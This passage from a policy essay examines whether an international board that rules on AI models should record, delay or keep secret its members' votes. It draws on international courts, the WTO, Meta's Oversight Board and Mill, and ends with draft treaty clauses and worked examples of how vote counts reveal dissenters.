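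Secrecy therefore protects a board when its members care about the decision and the danger comes from outsiders who can reward or punish them. It hides corruption when members care little about the decision and an honest, well-informed government at home would have caught them if votes were recorded. Recorded votes provide this check only if the government is honest. If a foreign state gives the government aid in return for a yes vote, the government will want its delegate to vote yes, and a recorded vote lets the foreign state confirm that the delegate did.

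An AI board could easily face both dangers in the same case. A powerful state might threaten the board's member governments to protect its leading company's model, while the company offered their delegates well-paid jobs. A secret ballot would help against the threats but hide the effect of the job offers. Having two officials from each government mark the ballot together would partly solve this, because the company would have to corrupt both of them and the foreign state still couldn't see how they voted. Banning delegates from working for a regulated company for some years after they leave the board would also help, because the company could otherwise openly reward them with jobs long after the vote.

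## Holding members to account through reasons, dissents and terms of office

A secret ballot protects members from threats, but it also stops an honest government from finding out that its delegate has sold a vote. A board can recover some accountability without publishing votes, because the people who hold it to account do not all need the same information.

### Who needs names and who needs reasons

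The public mainly wants to know whether the board does its job well. To judge this, people need the board's rulings and reasons and, later, a record of what happened to the models it approved. They can tell whether the board took an alarming test result seriously without knowing which member raised it. If the reasons include minority views, they can also tell whether the case was close.

The board's joint reasons do little to help a principal judge an individual member. Good arguments from ten colleagues can conceal the fact that a member always sides with a home company. The principal has to learn how that member voted, or hear from someone who knows.

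A company or state that wants to challenge a ruling needs the reasons, the evidence and the names of the members who took part. It should get the names before the vote, while it can still object to a member who owns shares in a rival company.

| Purpose | Reasons | Who took part | How each member voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public judging the board | Needed | Useful | Not needed |
| Principal judging a member | Useful | Needed | Needed, at least by a trusted reviewer |
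| Company or state challenging a ruling | Needed | Needed | Rarely needed |

### The judicial trilemma

International courts have tried several combinations of these disclosures. In 2017 Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argued that such courts face a "judicial trilemma", in which a court can fully achieve at most two of three things: independence, accountability and visible individual votes. By accountability they mainly mean that governments can decide whether a judge gets another term. They drew on interviews with nineteen current and former judges at four courts, but did not present these judges as a representative sample.

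The pressure on a judge is roughly the chance that the government learns of a vote it dislikes, multiplied by the resulting fall in the chance of reappointment and by how much the judge wants to stay. If that fall is from 90% to 50%, a judge whose votes are published loses 40 percentage points by casting such a vote. If votes are secret but one in ten leaks, the expected loss is four points. If the court allows only one term, there is no reappointment to lose, so the court can publish votes without creating this pressure.

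| Court | Judges' terms | What outsiders see | What the court gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice | Nine years, renewable | Named votes and signed opinions | Some independence |
| European Court of Human Rights, since 2010 | Nine years, not renewable | Signed opinions, including dissents | Accountability through reappointment |
| EU Court of Justice | Six years, renewable | One joint judgment, without dissents or a count | Visible votes |
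| WTO Appellate Body, as designed | Four years, renewable once | Joint reports, with any individual opinions unsigned | Visible votes |

Dunoff and Pollack claim that combining a renewable term with a public vote is a constant threat to a judge's independence, though they do not claim that every judge in that position gives in to pressure.

When negotiators were creating the EU court's predecessor around 1950, a Belgian delegate, Fernand Muûls, objected that six-year renewable terms would leave the judges at the mercy of ministers. He asked for nine years, without success. The Dutch delegation suggested publishing dissents, but the others rejected the idea. The French then proposed adding an advocate general, who publishes a signed opinion on a case before the judges decide but has no vote. Maurice Lagrange, who drafted the court's statute, later called the post a sort of compensation for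 the ban on dissents.

An AI board could borrow this idea by having a non-voting adviser publish an opinion on each model. If the board disagreed, the public could compare the two sets of reasons. The adviser would be as exposed to pressure as a judge who signs a dissent, so a single term would suit the post.

De Búrca (2017), in *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack*, summarises a reply by Gleider Hernández, who found the trilemma selective and too American and wanted to add the court's collective authority as a fourth value. Collective authority matters for an AI board that has to persuade a powerful state to obey. A company ordered to withdraw a model would quote a signed dissent in interviews, especially one by a well-known scientist. But a board that hides a six-to-five split may lose more authority if the split leaks.

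### How far judges favour their own states

The International Court of Justice names the judges on each side, so researchers can test them for national bias. In *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, Posner and de Figueiredo (2005) examined the dozens of decisions the court had made since 1946. They found strong evidence that judges favour the states that appoint them and states about as rich as their own. Judges voted for their home state about 90% of the time. Some of those states deserved to win, so the raw figure overstates the bias, but the home-state preference also appeared in cases from 2005 to 2016.

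The evidence from the European Court of Human Rights is more reassuring. In *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008), Erik Voeten analysed judges' dissents there and found no evidence of systematic cultural or geopolitical bias. He did find some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to favour their own governments. The trilemma predicts this, since the judges in his data could still seek another term.

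Nobody can run either test on the EU Court of Justice, because it publishes no individual votes.

One biased vote matters more on an AI board than on the International Court of Justice. A state with no judge of its nationality on the Court may appoint one for the case, so each side usually has a sympathetic judge and their votes tend to cancel out. A company before an AI board may have a member from its home country, with no member sympathetic to the other side to offset that vote.

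Suppose one member of the example board always votes to approve home-country models, while the other ten are each right 70% of the time. The board then refuses a dangerous home-country model only if at least six of those ten vote to refuse it, which happens 85.0% of the time, compared with 92.2% when all eleven members are unbiased. The one biased vote therefore nearly doubles the rate of dangerous approvals, from 7.8% to 15.0%.

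If approval still takes six votes, excluding the biased member has the same effect as a vote to refuse. Approvals of dangerous models fall to 4.7%, but wrongful refusals of safe models rise to 15.0%. A board that makes members step aside should therefore appoint substitutes in advance, which restores the 92.2% if the substitute is as accurate as the other members.

### The blocked reappointment of 2016

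The World Trade Organization's rules kept individual opinions anonymous to protect the judges of its Appellate Body, the seven-member panel that heard appeals in trade disputes. Three members heard each appeal. In a 2001 case about France's ban on asbestos, the published ruling included one unnamed member's argument that the evidence of cancer was strong enough to treat asbestos as a different product from its safer substitutes.

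On 12 May 2016 the US government announced that it would block a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean judge at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Good Authority's *The U.S. is causing a major controversy in the World Trade Organization* explains that the US objected to his part in a series of decisions it disagreed with. WTO members appointed the judges by consensus, so one objection was enough to block his reappointment.

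Anonymity did little to protect Chang because each report named the three members who had heard the case. If nobody dissented, the report showed how all three had voted. If one unnamed member dissented, each of the three still had a two-in-three chance of having been in the majority. The United States also criticised his questions at hearings, which a secret vote could not have hidden, and it never had to prove how he had voted. The other Appellate Body members and several former members protested that tying a reappointment to particular cases would damage trust in the body's independence.

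Limiting members to a single term would have made it impossible to punish Chang this way, but the United States opposed that reform. The reform would not have stopped the United States from blocking new appointments, as it went on to do. In February 2018 it declined to support a proposal on appointments with 36 sponsors, counting the European Union as one (USTR's *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of the WTO Dispute Settlement Body* (2018) lists them). By December 2019 the Appellate Body had too few members to hear a new appeal.

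If an AI board appointed its members by consensus, a state could empty it by refusing to agree on replacements, whether votes were secret or recorded. The International Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights prevent this by keeping judges in office until their successors arrive. That rule has a smaller drawback, because a government that likes a departing member has a reason to delay the replacement. Majority appointment would avoid both problems, if states accepted it.

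### One term, and protection from dismissal

The European Court of Human Rights switched from six-year renewable terms to single nine-year terms in 2010. In *Judicial independence and impartiality*, Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023) report that judges wrote more opinions after the change. More of these opinions criticised the state that had appointed the judge, and fewer defended it. Judges on single terms were also more likely to treat a violation as part of a wider problem and to advise their own state on how to fix it.

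There are signs that votes moved in the same direction, with judges becoming less inclined to side with the state that had nominated them. The same reform also let single judges dispose of plainly hopeless applications, which may have changed the mix of cases. Still, ending reappointment should make judges less inclined to side with their own governments, and it is hard to see why a new filtering system would.

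*Judicial Trilemma Visits Latin American Judicial Politics* (Guim, 2017) gives a reason not to appoint members for life. Attacking a judge who will leave soon may not be worth the political damage, but there is more to gain from replacing a judge with life tenure. Ecuador's Congress dismissed the country's Supreme Court judges in 2004, although their terms had no end date.

A single term of medium length also gives governments fewer occasions to apply pressure. On the example board of 11 members, single six-year terms would require just under two new appointments a year (11 ÷ 6). Three-year renewable terms would require nearly four decisions a year about who stays (11 ÷ 3), each about someone with a voting record. Knowledge of AI dates quickly, however, so an expert appointed for work on this year's models may be out of touch by the end of a long term. Regular technical briefings would do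 more to keep members current than a reappointment contest.

A fixed term protects members only if governments cannot end it early. The statute of the International Court of Justice allows a judge to be dismissed only if all the other judges agree that the judge no longer meets the conditions for the job. On the example board, that would take ten votes, so one friend could keep a corrupt member in office. A two-thirds rule would take seven of the ten, which seems safer, provided that members can be dismissed only for misconduct or incapacity and never for how they voted.

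These protections don't work for a serving civil servant who votes on instructions. The ministry can recall the delegate the morning after a vote, and a delegate who could ignore the ministry would no longer be representing it. Secure single terms suit boards of independent experts, but if states insist on delegates, the board has to rely on other protections. Independent members would still need a ban on later jobs with regulated companies, since none of them can be reappointed.

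### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions about users' posts. The board rules on speech, not AI models, but it has an international membership, issues binding rulings on individual cases and publishes its reasons without disclosing how each member voted. Its June 2025 bylaws require members from seven regions of the world (Oversight Board, 2025).

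A panel of five members, normally chosen at random, hears each standard case, and at least one of them comes from the region the post mainly affects. They deliberate in private and may not abstain. Their written decision gives reasons and, if they cannot agree, sets out the dissenting or concurring views. The whole board sees the draft, and a majority of the board can send the case to a new panel. The board publishes a list of all its members but does not name the five who heard a case. Members may discuss a decision in public only through joint statements.

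Hiding which members sat protects them much better than the WTO's rule did. If the example board drew five of its eleven members at random and they split three to two, an outsider would see a 3/11 (27%) chance that any given member voted with the majority. If the full board split six to five and only the names were withheld, the chance would be 55%.

The protection is weaker if the rules reserve a seat for a particular member. If the member from the company's home country always sat on the panel, the chance that they were in a three-to-two majority would rise to 60%, and a unanimous ruling would reveal their vote. The Oversight Board's regional seat weakens the protection less because a region can have several members. An AI board with one member per country should ask the home country's expert for evidence and choose the panel at random.

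Small panels are also less accurate. If each member is right 70% of the time, the majority of a five-member panel is right 84% of the time, compared with 92% for eleven members. Review by the full board might recover some of the lost accuracy, as long as members who were not on the panel read the evidence as well as the draft.

Under the bylaws, members serve three-year terms for up to nine years in total, and those who have fulfilled their contractual duties are automatically approved for another term. The board's managers can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content. Renewal therefore need not depend on how a member voted, although someone still has to decide what counts as fulfilling the contract.

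Meta's Oversight Board explains its decision to the loser of a case but doesn't name the panellists who made it. This serves the public reasonably well. It is worse for a user who suspects a panellist of bias, because the user has to trust the board's own process for removing members with a conflict of interest from the case. Meta also funds the board and appoints the trustees who oversee it. The funding is irrevocable and covers at least six years in advance, which reduces Meta's influence but doesn't end it. An AI board paid for by the companies it regulated would need at least as much independence from them.

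### A reviewer who can see the votes

The Oversight Board's members must disclose possible conflicts of interest, and staff record those too minor for recusal. Members must also report suspected breaches of the code to the board's director, or to the trustees if the director is involved. The board promises confidentiality and no retaliation, and it can discipline members who know of a breach and do not report it.

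A similar channel would help an AI board deal with threats. The diplomats who described American pressure before the shipping vote spoke to reporters anonymously. If members could report such threats in confidence to an outside review body, that body could warn the board while there was still time to postpone the vote or hold it by secret ballot. The reports should not go to the chair or the director, who may depend on the powerful states making the threats.

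The review body could also keep the register of conflicts and receive each member's votes in confidence. It would look for members who regularly favoured a home company or a former employer, question them, and publish its conclusions without the votes. A principal would then learn whether a member had a satisfactory explanation. That is less information than a full voting record provides, but it may be enough to decide whether to trust the member.

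The reviewers would need to be careful when a member has only a few home-country cases. A fair member who approves 60% of models would have a 4.6% chance of approving at least nine of ten home-country models by luck. If three such members each had ten home-country cases, the chance that at least one would look this suspicious is about 13%.

This arrangement requires a record of how each member voted, so it cannot work with a true secret ballot. The record would need protection from leaks and from access-to-documents requests like those in the EU. The reviewers should serve single terms, and the governments whose board members they investigate should not have sole power to choose them.

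### Is a vote a trust?

The best-known case for open voting comes from John Stuart Mill's *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). Mill argued that a vote gives the voter power over other people, and that nobody has a right to use that power for private ends. The voter holds it in trust for the public and should use it "under the eye and criticism of the public". He thought that merely having to account for a choice pushes people towards choices they can defend.

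The argument is stronger for an AI board than for the parliamentary elections Mill had in mind. A citizen casts one vote among millions and has to live under the result, while a board member casts one of eleven votes on a model that may affect billions of people who did not elect them. If members will not defend a vote in their own names, those people can fairly ask why they should accept it. Joint reasons don't fully answer them, because a good drafter can write sound reasons for a decision that some members supported for bad ones. Named votes also let outsiders find a bias that the board's own reviewers missed or preferred to overlook, as Posner and de Figueiredo did.

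Geoffrey Brennan and Philip Pettit revived the case for open voting in *Unveiling the Vote* (1990). In a large electorate, one vote almost never changes the result, so a person voting in secret has little reason to think hard about the common good. If neighbours can see the vote, wanting their good opinion gives the voter a reason. This argument is less convincing for a small board. On the example board, where each member is right 70% of the time, one member's vote decides the outcome in about 10% of cases because the other ten split evenly, so a member who cares about the result has good reason to vote carefully even in secret.

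A more serious problem for Mill's argument is that the people watching a member vote may not be the people for whom the member holds that vote in trust. An AI board should act for people in every country, but the people who can reward or punish a member's vote are the member's home government, home voters and future employers. The Federal Reserve's regional presidents set interest rates for the whole country, but they gave more weight to unemployment in their own districts once they expected outsiders to read the debate.

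Even if a board member's vote is a trust, who should see it remains an open question. In *Re Londonderry's Settlement* (1964), the English Court of Appeal held that trustees with discretion over how to distribute a family's money generally need not tell the beneficiaries their reasons. The beneficiaries can still go to court if they suspect bad faith. A confidential reviewer with access to the board's votes would give the public a comparable safeguard.

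Mill himself accepted secrecy where powerful people could coerce voters. In 1861 he argued that the secret ballot would have been justified in Britain thirty years earlier, when landlords and employers could punish tenants and workers for their votes, but that the voter's own selfishness had since become the greater danger. His test can give opposite answers for two members of the same AI board. It supports a secret vote for a member from a small state that depends on American ports or Chinese loans, because coercion is the greater danger there, and a recorded vote for a member whose country is home to a leading AI company, because the public has more to fear from that member's partiality.

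## Choosing a disclosure rule for each kind of AI decision

Mill's test can also give different results for two decisions by the same member, so a single disclosure rule will suit some of a board's work badly. Many international organisations already require different majorities for different types of decision, as Forethought notes, and an AI board could vary disclosure similarly. Designers of AI bodies have so far mostly left the question open.

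### What the proposals leave open

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whether countries regulate AI to a common standard. States could then refuse products that rely on AI from uncertified countries. The proposal would put technical experts and civil society on the board alongside governments, and suggests reserving places for the states most advanced in AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. It also discusses weighted voting and consensus as ways to keep powerful states involved, but its governance sections have no rule on disclosing votes. This gap matters because a country that lost its certificate could lose access to large markets and would badly want to know who had voted against it.

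*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends that a network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models, judge whether a model's risk is unacceptable. If they found that it was, states would have to ensure that its development paused. The paper recommends no disclosure rule. It also recommends no voting procedure, so it is unclear who would decide if the British institute wanted a pause and the American one did not.

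The most detailed voting rules come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work towards AI far more capable than people. The treaty's Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China and would decide by consensus. Either country could also veto the decisions of a technical body beneath the council. Articles III and IV, on the council and on AI training, do not cover disclosure of votes. If a motion failed in a secret ballot, a member that had voted for it would know that the other had blocked it, but outsiders would not, so each government could blame the other.

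The vetoes in this draft also work differently before and after training starts. Training runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ calculations need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so either country can stop one from starting. The draft bans larger runs. Once a run is under way, the technical body can order a pause, but either country can veto the order. A government could use this veto to protect its own company's run, and without a disclosure rule the public might never find out.

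OpenAI's proposals are much less specific. In May 2026 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a US-led global body that included China, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In June, Altman and Pachocki's *Built for broad benefit* (2026) called for an international organisation that could help slow frontier development when needed, but did not discuss its membership, voting or disclosure. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in July Altman named aviation safety rules, financial standards and the IAEA as models. Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) asked for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but proposed no body to vote on them. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting.

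The same month, Singapore's foreign minister proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Framework conventions set out general aims and leave much of the detail to later meetings, where countries may fail to agree on voting rules. The countries in the 1992 UN climate convention still have not agreed on voting rules, so they decide by consensus. The founders of an AI body could likewise never agree on a disclosure rule if they postpone it.

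### Four questions for the drafter

A drafter can choose a rule for each decision by answering four questions:

1. Who votes? Secrecy does more for independent experts than for delegates, whose ministries know their votes anyway.
2. Who can reward or punish the voters, and how? The answer should name particular companies, governments and future employers, along with what each could offer or threaten. The rule should hide votes from people who would corrupt them and show votes to people who would correct them.
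3. Can anyone later tell whether the decision was right? If so, releasing names after the result is known lets others judge members on their accuracy. If not, the published reasons matter more.
4. What must stay confidential? Usually this is the evidence and seldom the names. An exception is a case in which the names would show which countries had received secret intelligence.

The second question often has conflicting answers, because the same vote may need both protection from a foreign state and scrutiny by the public at home. In that case, the drafter can split the decision between two bodies or let a trusted reviewer see the votes.

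### Twenty combinations

The best argument for each voting method depends on the decision:

| Decision | Recorded vote | Unattributed vote | Delayed release | Secret ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving or suspending a model | Outsiders can test for national bias | The company learns how close the vote was | Reviewers can compare votes with how the model behaved | Bribes and threats work less well |
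| Setting a risk threshold | Citizens can hold their government to its choice | Governments see how far experts disagree | Reviewers can score the experts' estimates | Small states can defy a powerful one |
| Finding a breach | Other states see who supports the finding | Outsiders see how divided the board was | Inspectors can finish before the accused retaliates | The accused cannot single out its critics |
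| Issuing an emergency order | Nobody can dodge responsibility | Members can vote quickly on a call | Members are safer while an attack continues | A powerful state cannot tell who resisted it |
| Appointing an official | Outsiders can look for traded votes | The winner knows how broad the support is | Vote trading may come to light later | The winner cannot favour supporters |

Some of these arguments are much stronger than others.

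### Rulings on a single model

An unattributed vote is the weakest choice for a ruling on one company's model, because a single member could tell the company how everyone voted. A recorded vote gives members with strong leanings a reason to follow the evidence, but it lets the company and its home government see whom to blame. A secret ballot prevents that, but then a reviewer can't check how each member voted.

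Delayed release is a compromise between secrecy and immediate publication, but a delay alone is weak protection against bribery. Suppose a developer makes Dal Bó's offer of $100 a vote, plus a huge sum for a decisive one, but pays only when the names come out five years later. If members could earn 10% a year on their money, the developer would have to promise $161 to match $100 today. Eleven votes would cost about $1,770, compared with $1,100 if the board published names at once. Members' doubt that the developer will pay protects the board more, because no court enforces a bribe and the company may not exist in five years. A large state will still exist, so its threats are easier to believe.

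Delayed release with sealed votes is the best choice for experts serving single terms. Each expert signs a ballot that only an independent review body sees until the release date. Colleagues can't leak votes they haven't seen, and the review body can still check whether a member always favours a company from their home country. If government delegates make the ruling, their ministries already know how they voted, and a recorded vote at least lets their citizens know too.

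### Risk thresholds

How much danger the public should accept is a political choice, so governments should make it by recorded vote. The best objection is that recorded votes expose members to pressure. The United States threatened supporters of the shipping framework, which was also a general rule for a whole industry. Recorded votes are still the better default, as long as members can switch to a secret ballot if they are threatened.

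Before governments vote, each expert can estimate how likely a serious accident is at each possible threshold, and the board can publish the estimates without the experts' names. Scholefield and colleagues would instead have the safety institutes set the threshold, which would be quicker but would leave the decision to unelected bodies.

### Findings of breach

When the accused is a state, the board should immediately publish how each member voted, because other states may act on the finding and need to know who supports it. However, some members may abstain for fear of retaliation, as the IAEA's vote on Iran suggests.

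Later evidence may also show which votes were right. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and independently audit limits on frontier AI development. If they can, a government that votes to clear a guilty ally may later have to explain its vote. When the accused is a company, the case resembles a ruling on a model, so sealed expert votes are the better choice.

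### Emergency orders

Eleven governments cannot hold a proper debate during an attack, so someone has to act first. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body tighten the limits on training immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and either the United States or China could block approval. Under the EU's rule for urgent measures, by contrast, a measure stays in force for up to six months unless a qualified majority opposes it.

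This default can matter more than the disclosure rule. Suppose three members of the example board are too frightened to vote, and each of the other eight is right 70% of the time, independently:

| Rule | Justified orders that survive | Unjustified orders that survive |
|---|---|---|
| The order lapses unless six members vote to keep it | 55% | 1% |
| The order stands unless six members vote to end it | 99% | 45% |

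It makes sense to let an order stand for the first few weeks, when a mistake mainly costs the company some sales, and then require six votes to extend it. Those votes can stay sealed, because members who support an order may become targets themselves.

The director has no such protection, because everyone knows who signed the order. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body serves four years and can serve a second term only if the council agrees. One offended government could block the second term, as the United States did with Seung Wha Chang at the World Trade Organization. Limiting the head to a single term would remove this threat.

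### Appointments

A secret ballot is best for choosing a director or inspectors, as at the IAEA. Publishing how each government voted years later might expose some vote trading, but it would also let governments make deals that they settle once the votes are published. Secret ballots don't stop gifts to voters, so candidates should have to publish what they spend on their campaigns.

### Making every vote public

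A board could avoid these distinctions by recording every vote. Outsiders could then test every member for bias, and nobody would have to trust a review body or go to court for the voting records.

A state with enough power can use the voting record as a list of people to punish. Supporters of open voting can answer that publicity exposes the bully too, but it did not keep the shipping framework from stalling. Reporters learned about the threats over the framework, and governments that gave way did so in front of their own citizens. The pressure could be worse on an AI board, because the United States could threaten to cut off access to its AI supercomputers. Recording every vote would suit a board whose members had little to fear from any one country, but members of an AI board are unlikely to be in that position.

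### Making every vote secret, with full reasons

Here the board votes by true secret ballot and publishes detailed reasons in its own name. The company can then see what to fix without anyone finding out which members to threaten. But secrecy also means that a captured member can vote for a company from their own country for years without anyone noticing. Other safeguards, such as bans on later jobs with regulated companies, address only known ties.

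The board may also be unable to write reasons that a majority accepts. Suppose four members want to suspend a model only because it could help someone make a pathogen, and three others only because its safeguards against hacking are poor. The remaining four reject both arguments. The board suspends the model by seven votes to four, but seven members reject the first ground and eight reject the second. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. After a secret ballot, the person drafting the reasons may not know that this has happened.

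The board can solve this by voting secretly on each ground as well as on the outcome. It would then publish the grounds that a majority accepted, or say that no ground had a majority. The company would know that it had to address both complaints. Not every vote should be secret, though, because publishing the grounds explains the decision but does not prevent capture.

### Experts first, then governments

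In a two-stage design, experts cast sealed votes on the evidence, and governments then vote by name on whether to act on the finding. This fits Mattozzi and Nakaguma's advice to let technical experts vote in secret and politicians in public. Some organisations could add an expert stage without a new treaty. For example, the council of the World AI Cooperation Organization can set up subsidiary bodies (Magliveras 2026), though the organisation would still need the power to rule on models.

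The EU's experience with genetically modified crops is the best argument against this design. The European Food Safety Authority assesses each crop before governments vote, but the governments still left the decisions to the Commission. A government under threat can also abstain.

It would help to have a suspension take effect at once and stand unless six of the eleven governments voted to overturn it. A frightened government could then leave the suspension in place by abstaining. To get the model back on sale, a powerful state would need six governments to reject the experts' finding publicly. World Trade Organization rulings were even harder to block, because they took effect unless every member, including the one that had won the case, agreed to reject them.

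The same default is dangerous when the experts wrongly approve a model, because frightened governments would leave it on sale. One remedy is to let any four governments send an approval back to the experts once. The design still gives a lot of power to unelected experts, but it is the most promising of the three for rulings on models.

### A suspension by seven votes to four

Suppose a company in Country A, which has a member on the example board, releases a new model. Country B's intelligence service tests it and finds that it gives dangerous help with pathogens. Country B shows the full results to five members with security clearance and gives the others a summary. The board votes seven to four to suspend the model, with Country A's member voting against.

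In the two-stage design, eleven experts cast these votes. The eleven governments then vote on overturning the suspension, with four in favour, four against and three abstaining. The suspension stands because overturning it takes six votes. It would have ended if the rule had instead required six governments to confirm it.

| Design | When | What the board publishes | Who can exert pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
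| All public | Same day | All names, the count, and reasons without the secret results | The company and Country A, on the seven who voted to suspend |
| | After one year | Test details that are no longer sensitive | The same two, if the company applies again |
| | After five years | Most of Country B's results | Future employers, who can read every member's record |
| All secret | Same day | The outcome, and reasons without the secret results | Country A, on the other ten members, without knowing who opposed it |
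| | After one year | Test details that are no longer sensitive | Country A, still guessing |
| | After five years | Most of Country B's results, but no names | Hardly anyone, though nobody can check for capture either |
| Two stages | Same day | The experts' count and reasons, without names or secret results | Country A, on governments that have yet to vote |
| | When governments vote | Each government's vote | Country A, on governments that did not support it |
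| | After one year | Test details that are no longer sensitive | Country A, on governments, if the case returns |
| | After five years | The experts' names, if all eleven have left office | Companies and states, on the former experts' careers |

No single member decided the seven-to-four vote, because six votes for suspension would have remained if one member had switched. If the vote were public and the board had to decide again, Country A would need only two of the seven to abstain. In the two-stage design, it would need two more governments to vote openly for putting the model back on sale, which is harder to arrange.

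Under full secrecy, Country A would have to guess which members had voted to suspend. Even if someone leaked the count, Country A would know only that seven of the other ten had done so. If it punished one of the ten at random, it would have a 30% chance of punishing one of its own supporters.

The board should release all eleven experts' names together, after the last of them has left office. Suppose it had published a tally of seven to four for suspension and then released each name as that expert left. If the first nine votes were seven for and two against, everyone would know that the two experts still in office had voted against suspension. With single six-year terms, the board would have to wait at most six years to release all the names.

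Immediate publication could also reveal something about the secret evidence. Country A's intelligence service would know which seven people had found the case convincing, and could reasonably guess that they included most of the five who had seen the full file.

The board still has to give the company a fair explanation. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA, which lets governments brief its director general and a few staff in private, makes staff sign non-disclosure agreements, and keeps its own ability to check what it hears. They also suggest that an AI organisation could consider a standard even if the state recommending it will not explain the technical reasons. An unexplained recommendation would be too weak a basis for a suspension, because Country B might want to damage a rival's leading company. The board's own cleared testers should repeat at least part of the test.

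It would also help for the board to vote twice, first on the open evidence and then on all of it. If five members voted for suspension on the open evidence and seven on the full evidence, the company would learn that the secret results had decided the case. Each member's votes would have to be sealed in both rounds, or everyone would see who had changed their mind.

### Model clauses

These clauses assume a board with eleven experts on single six-year terms, a council of eleven governments, and an independent review body. They belong in the founding treaty, as the EU court rulings suggest.

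1. The experts shall rule on models, and on breaches by companies, by sealed vote. Each expert shall sign a ballot that only the review body may see before the release date.
2. A suspension shall take effect at once and shall stand unless six governments vote to overturn it. Any four governments may send an approval back to the experts once.
3. Governments shall vote by name on overturning a suspension, on risk thresholds and on breaches by states. They shall elect the director and the inspectors by secret ballot.
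4. The board shall publish its reasons with every ruling and identify the grounds that a majority accepted. It may withhold details that would help someone build a weapon, expose an intelligence source or reveal a trade secret. It shall review each omission after one year.
5. The review body shall publish all the experts' votes on a case together, once five years have passed and every expert who voted has left office.
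6. Before debate on a case begins, any three voters or the review body may propose a different voting method. The voters shall decide on the proposal by secret ballot. The proposal needs eight votes, or six if the review body has found a credible threat against a voter. Nobody may propose a different method for an election.
7. In an emergency, the director may suspend a model for up to 30 days. The experts may end the suspension sooner by six votes. It shall lapse after 30 days unless six experts vote to extend it.
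8. No government may demand proof of a sealed or secret vote, and no voter may offer it. Any change to these clauses shall apply only to later votes.

The sixth clause needs the most care. If one member could demand a recorded vote, an accused state could use it to identify its accusers, as Iran did at the International Maritime Organization. Requiring three members makes that harder, though a state with two allies could still make the proposal. The vote on which method to use also has to be secret, because an open vote would show who felt threatened. The eight-vote requirement lets four members stop a narrow majority from hiding a favour to a company. But a state threatening the others could also block secrecy with three allies, so six votes are enough once the review body has confirmed the threat. Members have to choose the method before the debate, when they know less about who would gain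 from secrecy.

Some of these choices have much better support than others:

| Choice | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Putting secrecy in the treaty | Evidence from EU court rulings |
| Sealed votes for experts | Some evidence, from models, experiments and the shipping threats, though research on the Federal Reserve found benefits from publicity |
| Letting a suspension stand unless governments overturn it | Some evidence that pressured or reluctant governments abstain, but no test of this rule on an AI board |
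| Recorded votes for governments | Judgement that accountability to citizens is worth the risk of threats |
| Secret election of the director | Judgement, with the IAEA as a precedent |
| Waiting five years to publish names | Judgement, since the Federal Reserve's five-year delay did not stop members from speaking differently |
| Letting an emergency order run for 30 days | Judgement, with the period borrowed from Scher and colleagues |
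| Three voters to propose a new method, and eight or six to adopt it | Judgement alone |

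## Running the vote and checking that the rule works

Even when a board keeps its ballots secret, outsiders can often work out individual votes from the result. A unanimous count is the simplest case. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on difficult questions about medicines, and in March 2026 one of them chose the virus strains for the next flu vaccine. The FDA's *Summary Minutes 191st Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) give only the vote totals, seven to nil on each of two questions. However, the minutes list eight voting members as present and note that one left before the vote, so anyone can name all seven who voted yes.

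### What a count of ten to one gives away

Suppose the example board approves a powerful country's model by ten votes to one, and that country wants to know who voted no. One member had criticised the model in public, so before the vote outsiders put that member's chance of voting no at 60%, and the chance for each of the other ten at 5%. They assume that members vote independently.

To find the likely dissenter, they turn each chance into odds, meaning the chance of voting no divided by the chance of voting yes. The critic's odds are 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and each of the others' are 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053. The chance that a given member cast the only no vote is that member's odds divided by the sum of everyone's odds:

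1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 10 × 0.053) = 0.74

The country can therefore be 74% sure that it has found its opponent. The formula works because the chance that a given member is the only dissenter equals that member's odds of dissenting multiplied by the chance that nobody dissents. The chance that nobody dissents is the same for all eleven members, so it cancels out. If all eleven had seemed equally likely to dissent, each would have had only a 9% chance of being the dissenter after a ten-to-one vote.

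The critic's vote is harder to hide when more members dissent, because the critic is more likely to be among them. After a count of nine to two, the chance that the critic was one of the two dissenters is 86%.

Members can also combine what they know. If the board suspends a model by eight votes to three, and the three who voted no tell the same government how they voted, that government knows that the other eight voted to suspend. If the board had announced only the outcome, the government would still know that at least six of those eight voted to suspend, because a suspension needs six votes.

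### Three ways to hide the count

The board could publish only the outcome. It could publish the count in bands, such as "nine or more in favour" and "six to eight in favour". Or it could add up the votes from several decisions and publish the total. After a vote of ten to one, outsiders would put the chance that the critic voted no at:

| What the board publishes | Chance that the critic voted no |
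|---|---|
| The exact count | 74% |
| "Nine or more in favour" | 58% |
| Only that the board approved the model | 60% |
| A total of 50 votes to 5 for five similar decisions | 59% for each decision |

None of these remedies gets the figure much below 60%, because that is what outsiders believed before the vote. A member who wants the protection of a secret ballot should avoid taking sides in public beforehand.

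Bands work badly when the board is more divided. If the board announces "six to eight in favour", the chance that the critic voted no rises to 92%. With these odds, only about 6% of votes would fall in that band, but those are the contentious ones, when members most need protection.

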